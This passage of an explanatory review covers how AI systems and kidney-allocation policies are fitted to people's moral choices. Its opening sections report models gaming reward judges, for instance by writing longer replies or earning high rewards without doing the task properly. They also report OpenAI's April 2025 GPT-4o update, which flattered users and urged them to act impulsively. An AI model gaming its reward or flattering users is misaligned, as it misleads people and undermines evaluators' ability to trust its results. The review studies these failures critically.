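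The large model's ratings may not match how readers would rate the stories. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it picked those from training with the direct judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the run's rating was at its highest. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that thousands of others start the same way. This repetition could not have occurred in the fitting data, because different people wrote those stories.

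### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same kind of problem has affected ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

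The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. It initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

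Users in the trial liked the model, so the reward signal may have predicted approval in the moment fairly accurately. But that approval is a poor measure of whether a reply is good for someone. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The user trial relied on much the same kind of feedback, so it was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up ratings may not be the only cause.

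### Would wider data and larger models solve the problem?

Developers might reply that these failures will fade with more varied data and larger models. Some evidence supports this. Models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, a common pattern called *accuracy on the line* that *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) discusses. Lai and colleagues also found that more capable models gave poor reasons for correct choices less often. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, 1.6% to 5.6%, though it probably benefited from having also written the reference reasons and judged the answers.

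Larger reward models are often better for training too. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a system trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer replies, while reply length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Raychev and colleagues also found clear gains from larger judges, even when the judge was already bigger than the model being trained.

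Other results are less encouraging about larger models. Zhou and Li found that a 235-billion-parameter model beat the best small model of the same general type by only 3 percentage points in pairwise comparisons on the *RMGAP* tasks. In Ma and colleagues' test, one 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that reward models for video improved a lot between 1 and 8 billion parameters but little between 8 and 14 billion, and that the gap between their scores for good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models less often gained high rewards without doing the task properly, but the lowest rate, from the largest model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

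The system in training may also be getting larger, which can make the reward model less reliable. When Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning judge of fixed size, the rated quality of their largest writing model peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined. The next largest peaked at about 320 steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at around 460. The researchers suggest that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although their data do not establish the cause.

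The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied systems in which several artificial agents learn from recorded data to work together. Adding new kinds of task improved performance on unfamiliar tasks far more than adding data from existing tasks. This setting is very different from moral choice, but the kidney example also suggests that variety matters, since only pairs with larger gains could distinguish its two versions.

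Wider data help with gaps that someone has noticed. A hospital can add children and dependents to its survey once it realises they are missing, but it cannot add a consideration that none of its designers has thought of. Fitting a larger model to the same answers would not supply that consideration either.

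## Are people's moral choices stable and shared enough to serve as a target?

Even a survey that covers every relevant kind of patient records only what some people answered on a particular day. Before a hospital treats those answers as a target, it needs to know whether the same people would answer much the same way next week, and whether answers that differ between people can sensibly be combined into one policy. Reliability is the degree to which a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers can measure it by repeating questions, but most surveys of moral choices ask each person each question only once.

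### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to judge pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be contested, appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants were less likely to notice the repetition. The researchers ran two studies and analysed everyone who had given at least 300 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

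They measured stability as the share of occasions on which a participant chose the patient he or she usually chose. In the second study, it averaged about 99% for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the contested ones. Individuals varied from 50% to 100% on the contested pairs, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. (In the first study, stability was 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be contested, but only one of those pairs really divided people.)

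Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes in participants' answers. In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 5, while patient B would gain 20 years and has waited 3. Participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer to this pair and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Their answers were also less stable when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the two patients in a pair similar totals, so many of the changes probably involved close decisions.

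Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more people, following 404 participants over three to five sessions and showing them six pairs twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out before a third session. If the people who stayed were unusually conscientious, participants in a one-off survey may give less stable answers.

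The measure also overstates how stable people's choices are. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would appear about 66% stable over six presentations, because they would usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance.

Other moral judgements change too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, then asked them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% switched sides of the scale. Someone who gives their usual answer 92% of the time will switch between two occasions about 15% of the time, so these judgements were probably somewhat steadier than those about contested kidney pairs. However, the percentages leave out changes to or from the scale's neutral midpoint.

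### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a participant picks the usual patient in a contested pair 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. The best possible model always predicts the usual patient and is right 86% of the time. No amount of extra data can improve on that. Two of the participant's own sessions agree even less often, because they match only when both answers are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

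0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.740 + 0.020 = 76%

A model with 80% accuracy on this pair would predict a participant's next answer better than the participant's last answer does. If half the participants never changed their answers and the other half gave their usual answer 72% of the time, the average accuracy ceiling would still be 86%, but answers from two sessions would match about 80% of the time.

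A hospital that sees 86% accuracy can tell whether the model is faulty or has reached the ceiling only if the survey repeated some questions. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to individual participants averaged 89% accuracy, while the participants were 93% stable across the six repeated pairs. The comparison is rough because most of the pairs the models predicted were random. Still, it suggests that much of the remaining error was unavoidable for any model.

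The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model is fitted to only 60 answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with an artificial participant who followed one rule perfectly. That participant's session models agreed on 89% of pairs.

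Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed values who sometimes slips would also produce a gap, because the slips distort the fitted weights. People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but this is less surprising given how the models were built. The models that compared different people used all of each person's sessions, which made them steadier than the single-session models that compared people with themselves.

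Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of real drift in people's moral choices. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Independent mistakes would not produce that pattern, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Models also predicted new answers less accurately for unstable participants. Neural networks fitted to individual people had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for those who were stable in both. The gap was only 5 points when GPT-2, an old and small language model, was trained on everyone's answers together. However, this pooled model did worse than the personal models for every group. Personal models also tended to get worse for the unstable participants as more questions passed since training.

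### A change of mind or a slip?

Two participants might each choose patient A in six sessions out of ten. One goes back and forth unpredictably. The other chooses A six times, decides that past crimes shouldn't count, and chooses B from then on. Both are 60% stable, but averaging all ten sessions is reasonable only for the first. For the second, it would give past crimes a reduced weight, which this person never thought right, so the researchers should use only the last four sessions.

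When people's moral choices change over time, the order of their answers often doesn't show which ones are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues found that the half or so of participants whose answers were steadiest relied more and more on their single most important feature as the sessions went on. The later answers are the better guide if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones are better if they were tired after judging hundreds of patients and looked for a shortcut. The choices would look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that they need people's reasons as well.

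Whether people have reasons for changing their moral judgments matters for ethics as well as prediction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers welcome changes of mind that are based on reasons. But when someone gives incompatible verdicts on the same act without a reason, at least one verdict must be wrong, and there may be no way to tell which.

A participant who chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may also have been indifferent all along, believing that the two have equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients themselves are not indifferent. Researchers could help separate these cases by showing participants their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by, and why.

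### Turning many views into one policy

Even if each person's moral choices were perfectly stable, people would still disagree with each other, and the method of combining their views can matter as much as the views. Suppose a third of a population thinks only age should count, another third only dependents, and the rest only past crimes. If the hospital holds a vote on each feature, two-thirds vote against each, and the policy ignores all three.

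If the hospital instead fits a pooled model to forced choices between patients, it gets the opposite policy, which counts dependents, age and crimes. Nobody in the population supports either policy. When two patients differ only in dependents, one group chooses the patient with more, and the other two groups have no preference and split evenly, so two-thirds of the answers favour the patient with more dependents. The same happens with age and crimes.

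In 2017, Noothigattu and colleagues made the best-known proposal for combining moral choices, in which a driverless car would follow the averaged weights of models fitted to 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Those figures show that averaging closely approximates a vote among the models, but not that the models' votes would match the visitors' own, because the visitors never judged those dilemmas. Each visitor's model had 23 weights but was fitted to only about 14 answers. In a simulation with known preferences and ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and pointed to a later project with a few dozen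 people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh. Many of the participants made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Averaging also has a cost for minorities, which Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out for a population of two groups, each unanimous. Suppose 70% of people care only about life-years and 30% care only about waiting time, with both features on the same scale. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Plotted as arrows, the two groups' weights are at right angles, and the averaged arrow lies 23.2° from the majority's. If cases are equally likely to fall in any direction, the minority gets its way in this share of the disputed ones:

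23.2° ÷ 90° = 26%

That is a little below its 30% share of the population. The minority wins fewer disputes as the groups' values become more opposed, and would win only about 13% if the angle between them were 150°.

The majority can do even better by answering dishonestly. If its members answer as though waiting time counted against a patient, with a weight of −0.43, the average weight on waiting time falls to zero and the minority has no influence. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever each group settles on a fixed best response to the other, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website had little reason to answer dishonestly, but people might if they knew their answers would decide who gets a kidney.

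One alternative is to draw a participant at random for each case and follow that person's view. The minority then wins its full 30% of disputes and nobody gains by lying, but two identical pairs of patients could get different decisions.

Researchers partly determine the result when they choose whom to recruit. In Keswani and colleagues' pool, 16% of participants were over 50. If 60% of younger adults and 30% of people over 50 would choose the younger of two patients, a sample with this age mix would favour the younger patient by 55% to 45%. In a population where 45% of adults are over 50, about 53% would choose the older patient. Researchers can correct for age by giving older participants' answers more weight, but they can only correct for characteristics they recorded. They also can't use statistics to settle whether the right population is the general public, kidney patients, donors or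 doctors.

### When people would rather not choose

Most of these surveys make participants pick a patient. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can also choose to flip a coin. They gave the same 15 kidney questions to two groups and counted the votes for the more popular patient in each pair:

| | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
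|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Participants used the coin for 30% of their answers. If hesitant people chose at random when they had to choose, the more popular patient should have received about 77% of the votes in the first group. That patient received 83%, which suggests that about seven in ten hesitant answers went to the more popular patient.

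When people are forced to choose, a slight leaning can look like a firm preference. When two patients needed a kidney and differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. A model fitted to the forced choices would predict them very well, but it would also learn to deny a patient a kidney because of one extra drink a week.

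It is less clear what a hospital should do when people choose to flip a coin between patients. If most of them think a lottery is fair, the hospital has a reason to hold one, but if they just don't want to be responsible for the decision, it has a reason to ask someone else. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision, in which people hesitate because the patients seem too similar, because both seem deserving, or because each is better in some respect. No single model suited everyone.

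Language models show much less of this hesitation. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight models 14 pairs of kidney patients, 60 times each. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when offered that option, even when the researchers reworded it as "I need more information". One model will naturally vary less than a crowd, and a single person is fairly consistent too. But a hospital would probably use one model for all its patients, so that model's firm answers would replace the crowd's divided ones. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

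Further training on people's answers raised the best model's accuracy, with coin flips included, from 45% to 66%. The trained models treated drinking and dependents more as people did, and they began to flip coins. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the participant had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the participants' own coin flips. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, since the models had no information about the individual participants.

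### Does the noise cancel out?

Defenders of fitted models can reply that a public policy doesn't need each person's choices to be stable. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some Moral Machine visitors were poorly informed or inconsistent, but believe much of this noise cancels out across so many people.

The arithmetic supports them if people slip equally often in both directions. Suppose 53% of people usually choose A, the rest usually choose B, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A's expected share of the votes is:

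0.53 × 0.86 + 0.47 × 0.14 = 52.2%

The noise narrows A's lead but does not reverse it, and with 10,000 voters the result would rarely move by more than a percentage point. Boerstler and colleagues doubt this because in one of their contested pairs A won just 52.9% of the choices, while individuals departed from their usual answers about 14% of the time. The small sample is a bigger worry for that pair, because another group of 52 participants could easily have given a result seven points higher or lower.

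Noise that leans one way does not cancel. Suppose now that only 47% usually choose A, but they slip 5% of the time, while B's supporters slip 25% of the time:

0.47 × 0.95 + 0.53 × 0.25 = 57.9%

A wins by a wide margin even though most people usually choose B, and a larger survey would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The coin-flip experiment suggests this worry is realistic, because hesitant people did not split evenly when they had to choose.

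Further evidence comes from people's ratings of AI conversations and harmful requests, which developers use to fit reward models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters were inconsistent in systematic ways. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. But an average that moves this much when some raters are removed is hardly stable enough to settle a contested case.

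Removing inconsistent people is not a safe remedy either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A 75% of the time may have a weak but real preference for it. In the kidney data, Keswani and colleagues found that the least stable participants considered the most features, while the most stable relied on a few. A hospital that kept only the consistent answers would therefore reduce the influence of people who consider more about the patients.

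## Do choices in experiments measure what people hold to be right?

People could give consistent answers about kidney patients, and agree with one another, without those answers reflecting what they think is right, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the attribute it is said to measure. Psychologists look for two kinds of failure.

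A measure can miss part of the attribute. If a survey about fair allocation describes only how much each patient would gain from a transplant, someone who thinks fairness means not passing over the same patient twice has no way to show it. A measure can also pick up something other than the attribute. Suppose 60% of participants believe that a parent should get the kidney before a childless patient, and another 15% choose the parent only because they want to seem kind. The survey will record 75% support. (Samuel Messick, whose theory of testing made the distinction standard, called the failures construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance.)

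Held-out testing does not reveal either failure, because people who want to seem kind will answer the held-out questions with the same aim.

Mistakes of this kind have already affected patients. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how health-care models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, which led to racial disparities in access to care. Even a model that predicts costs very accurately can direct care to the wrong patients.

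### Sacrificial dilemmas

Much research on moral choice uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger onto the track. Researchers usually call pushing the "utilitarian" answer, after the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most total well-being, with each person's well-being counting equally. The name suggests that people who would push are unusually concerned for the good of all.

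Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested that suggestion in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. In their first study, 194 Americans answered four sacrificial dilemmas, rated business misdeeds such as padding an expense account by $3,000, and completed questionnaires on psychopathic traits and empathy. People who gave more "utilitarian" answers tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and to judge the misdeeds more leniently (0.25).

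These correlations are weak. Psychopathy scores account for only about 8% of the variation in the answers (0.29 squared), so plenty of people who would push the stranger are not callous. But if the answers reflected concern for everyone's good, the correlations should have the opposite sign. Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that a sincere utilitarian might also take a relaxed view of conventional rules about property, so they also asked about things an impartial person ought to favour, such as giving part of an unexpected bonus to a charity that works in poor countries. People who gave more "utilitarian" answers showed no more impartial concern for others, even after controlling for antisocial traits.

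The answers also depend on who would die. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites experiments in which people's willingness to sacrifice someone changed with whether the people involved were foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives, differences that an impartial person would ignore.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) then introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two attitudes the dilemmas had not separated. The paper defines instrumental harm as a willingness to hurt innocent people for a better outcome, and impartial beneficence as concern for everyone's well-being, near or far. The two were independent in the general population. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. But the two attitudes were closely correlated among moral philosophers, which may help explain why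 researchers who knew the philosophical theory took one as a sign of the other.

A model fitted to sacrificial dilemmas may put a large weight on the number of lives saved and predict answers to further dilemmas very well. This doesn't justify a developer in calling that weight "concern for the greater good" and using the model to divide a health budget between citizens and refugees. The participants' answers showed how they felt about killing one person to save five, but not how generous they would be towards refugees.

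### Hypothetical and real choices

In most moral experiments, the answers have no consequences for anyone. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets gave participants a choice they believed would have consequences. Participants saw one mouse in a cage and five in another. They believed the five would get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. About one in six participants did nothing, while about one in three people who only read about the situation said they would do nothing.

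The participants had also answered ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, and those answers did not predict who would press the button. For a fitted model, this matters more than the difference between the groups. Researchers could measure a constant gap between hypothetical and real choices and correct for it, but they can't correct answers that fail to show which people would act. But each participant made only one real choice, which is a noisy measure of a person's tendencies, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship.

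Other psychologists disputed what the experiment meant. Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* that the dilemmas are mainly a tool for separating the mental processes behind a judgement, which is a different task from predicting behaviour. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects to classifying every decision to act as utilitarian and every decision to do nothing as deontological, meaning based on duties and rules. For example, someone might press the button simply because they can't bear to do nothing.

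Real stakes can also make people behave worse. In the "Pain versus Gain" experiment in *What we say and what we do* (2012), participants chose between money for themselves and sparing another person from electric shocks. People who made the choice for real were more willing to let the other person suffer than people who only imagined it. When the imagined version included more detail, people's answers were closer to the real choices.

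Real stakes made people more willing to step in and limit the total harm with the mice, but more selfish with the money, so no single correction would make hypothetical answers match real choices.

Temptation and fear influence real choices, so a model fitted to real behaviour can misrepresent what people hold to be right. Someone who says that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for money, and then takes the money, was probably telling the truth about his values. Participants in a kidney survey aren't tempted in this way because they gain nothing from either patient's death, but they also know that nobody will die if they choose carelessly.

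### How the question is worded

Participants in the Moral Machine chose what a driverless car *should* do. Researchers could also ask participants what they *would* do, whether an act is permissible, or what most people do. People answer these questions differently, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

Earlier work on trolley cases had found that people's judgements depend on the role of the person who acts. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found that this effect reversed when they moved the dilemma to a more familiar setting. When they staged some of the cases in a laboratory with real decisions, the original effect returned for judgements of what the person ought to do, but role had no effect on judgements of whether the act was morally right. Whether a model fitted to these judgements learned that role matters would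 therefore depend on which question people were asked.

Language models show large differences of the same kind. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six of them on short cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. The typical model answered yes to "Is it right to report it?" in more than 90% of cases. The models answered yes much less often to "Do people report it?", especially if the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers to "Do you report it?" were similar to their answers about what was right. The paper cites research in which people also distinguish between what is right and what others will do. A hospital that wants to know what its nurses approve of should therefore not fit a model to their guesses about what other nurses do.

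A less obvious problem arises when researchers collect factual judgments and use them to enforce a rule. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared such judgments with direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. For example, one group might see a photograph of a dog and judge whether it looks aggressive, while another sees the same photograph with a housing rule against aggressive dogs and judges whether the dog breaks the rule. People were more willing to say that the dog looked aggressive than that it broke the rule, even though the two answers should in principle match. This may be because they make allowances when an owner could get into trouble.

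Models trained on the factual answers therefore found more violations than models trained on judgements about the rule. The choice of question could affect a model's performance more than the amount of data did, though AI developers usually worry far more about the amount.

The same thing could happen when a hospital allocates kidneys. Suppose it asks people whether each patient "has looked after their health", then gives lower priority to patients for whom the answer was no. Many of the people who said no might have objected if they had known how their answer would be used.

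### Judging everyday driving

Philosophers and psychologists have criticised trolley cases as a poor guide to driving, since few drivers ever choose whom to kill, while all of them make everyday decisions such as whether to speed up at a yellow light. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* describes an alternative that Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and a colleague developed using everyday traffic scenes. It is based on the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, according to which people judge an act by the person's character or intentions, what the person does and the outcome. The researchers designed seven scenes for virtual reality, each in eight versions, and planned to collect judgements from thousands of people to train driverless cars.

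The study meant to validate the approach, *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025), was smaller and simpler. It used written stories and analysed ratings from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each participant read one version of each of two stories. In one, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man is taking his mother's cat to the vet. Participants rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

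Across the two stories, obeying the traffic rules raised the rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2 and a good outcome by about 1. Almost anyone would expect a caring parent who drives safely to be rated above an abusive one who causes an accident, so this alone is not a demanding test. Yet the model failed it on the cat story, where the three ingredients and the participants' ethical outlooks together explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 49% for the school story. The researchers had included two stories to show that the model's predictions hold across situations, but they dropped the cat story from the later analyses.

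The university was more confident in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, where Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" about driving and that "we can generalize the findings". The study found no significant difference between philosophical schools in how much weight people gave the three ingredients. But it classed only 37 participants as deontologists, which leaves four or five for each version of the school story. With groups this small, the study could miss substantial disagreement between philosophers of different schools.

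Pflanzer and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they point out that the stories contain no automated vehicles, that participants judged other people's driving rather than making decisions themselves, and that most participants were North American. They also note that the stories reveal how things turned out. A car has to act on risks before the outcome is clear, and people tend to judge a driver more harshly when the same risk ends badly.

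It is also unclear how a car would use two of the three ingredients, since it has no character and can't know the outcome in advance. That leaves only the deed. The study didn't compare its stories with trolley cases, so it gives no evidence that the stories are the better measure. They cover more of what people care about on the road, but the ratings also reflect reactions to bad parents and bad luck.

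### In defence of artificial cases

Experimenters have a good reason to use artificial cases. A real crash involves speed, visibility, blame and luck, so nobody could work out from it how much the victims' ages mattered to an observer. In an artificial case, the experimenter can change the age and keep everything else the same. Kidney surveys do this by drawing each patient's features at random, so that older patients do not always have fewer years to gain. Even Pflanzer and colleagues grant that trolley cases have a simple structure that other researchers can repeat, and their own stories, with three things that are either good or bad, are fairly similar.

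On this view, a dilemma, like a laboratory experiment, doesn't have to be realistic to be useful. This defence works if the experimenter wants to know whether people care about something at all. If people favour a younger patient when nothing else differs, they care about age or something they associate with it.

A fitted model must also capture how much each consideration counts when others are present. In the driving study, drivers of bad character got an average rating of 2.9 if they broke the rules and 4.7 if they obeyed them, a difference of 1.8 points. For drivers of good character, the ratings were 4.6 and 7.8, a difference of 3.2. An experiment that used only drivers of bad character would therefore have found an effect of obeying the rules just over half as large as one that used only drivers of good character. Both results would be correct, because the weight of obeying the rules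 depended on the driver's character.

Artificial cases are therefore safest to rely on when the experiment varies several considerations together and checks whether their effects are additive. If they are, the weights have some chance of carrying over to real cases. If not, the model also needs other features of the case as inputs, including those the experimenter left out to keep the experiment simple.

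### Do moral questionnaires travel?

Developers of language models would like to know whether their products reflect the values of people everywhere. To compare countries, a questionnaire has to measure the same thing in each of them. Psychologists test for this using a simple formula for how someone answers:

answer = starting point + strength × concern

The concern is what the researchers want to measure, such as how much a person cares about loyalty. The starting point accounts for how people in a country tend to answer a particular question regardless of their concern, and the strength is how closely the answer follows the concern.

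Suppose that people in two countries care equally about loyalty, with a concern of 4, and that the strength is 0.5 in both. If the starting point is 2 in one country and 3 in the other, the average answers will be 4 and 5. The two groups will seem to hold different values, though they differ only in how they respond to the question, perhaps because a word sounds milder in translation. If the strengths differ, even the gaps between people within one country can't be compared with the gaps in the other.

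Researchers have tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in this way. This questionnaire, one of the most widely used in moral psychology, divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) analysed a short version in 30 societies in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*. They found the same five concerns in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies, but the questions did not reflect those concerns equally strongly in both. In *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, Iurino and Saucier (2020) found that the division into five did not hold up well.

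The questionnaire may therefore help to show what people care about within one country, but it is a poor basis for ranking countries or pooling everyone's answers in a single fitted model. Forced choices between two patients avoid some of these problems, because participants don't have to decide how strongly they agree with a statement. But "three dependents" may mean something different in a country where grandparents usually raise the children.

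A questionnaire about values can also mislead researchers who use it to measure something else. In *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object to using moral foundations scores as evidence that a language model can apply moral principles. Someone who scores high on fairness might favour equal shares, shares in proportion to effort, or a lottery. These views could lead to three different decisions about who gets a kidney.

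### The right answer for the right reason

The same question of validity applies to the models, since a language model may give acceptable answers without responding to what makes them acceptable. Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, distinguish moral performance, which is the production of morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

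A system that responds to the right considerations is more likely to handle new cases well. Haas and colleagues argue that such competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", but they see several obstacles to testing for it. One, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that it reaches its answers by anything like the reasoning it displays. Another is that its training data may include the standard dilemmas, with commentary. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases in which testers change some details that matter morally and others that don't. For instance, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference.

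*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and only one made the models find the morally relevant facts in a stream of raw information. Having to find those facts can change the result. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-expert people on standard cases, where the relevant facts were already picked out, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones.

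*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether models' choices are orderly enough to reflect any weighing of values. It put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, such as monitoring a chemical leak, and worded each situation in five ways without changing any relevant fact. In the worst case, a model acted almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one case. These are worst cases from only three scenarios, and several models handled the chemical leak almost perfectly. Still, testing only one wording could have led to the wrong conclusion about most of the models.

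Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral judgments form a consistent ranking. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, covering seven kinds of wrong in each set of questions. In 36 of 60 sets, the model's leanings fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do so in only about one set in 400, so the models were far from random. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the two wrongs in the opposite order changed the ranking or whether there was one at all. In one case, it moved physical harm from worst of the seven to second mildest in Grok's ranking.

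When the researchers averaged all of a model's answers, four of the five models showed a clear ranking with physical harm as the worst wrong, which is also how most people rank it. But the averaged rankings did not match the ranking from any single set of answers, so a researcher who saw only the averages would have wrongly concluded that the models applied a stable set of values. The researchers took each choice from the model's first word, with reasoning switched off, and models that reason before answering may be more consistent. People's moral choices can also change with the order of the options.

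Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some tests understate what models can do. They re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. The models' essays typically covered 60% to 75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked three leading models to list the points, as the philosophers had, the lists covered 84% to 89%. In their view, the low scores partly measured how much the models included in their essays.

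That criticism is fair, but the new measure has its own validity problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either the small model is about as good at moral reasoning as the large one, or making a list mostly requires knowing what people tend to mention. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a list shows knowledge, while a good answer also has to organise the considerations. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. He thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, but accepts that understanding reasons may not be the best route to acting on them.

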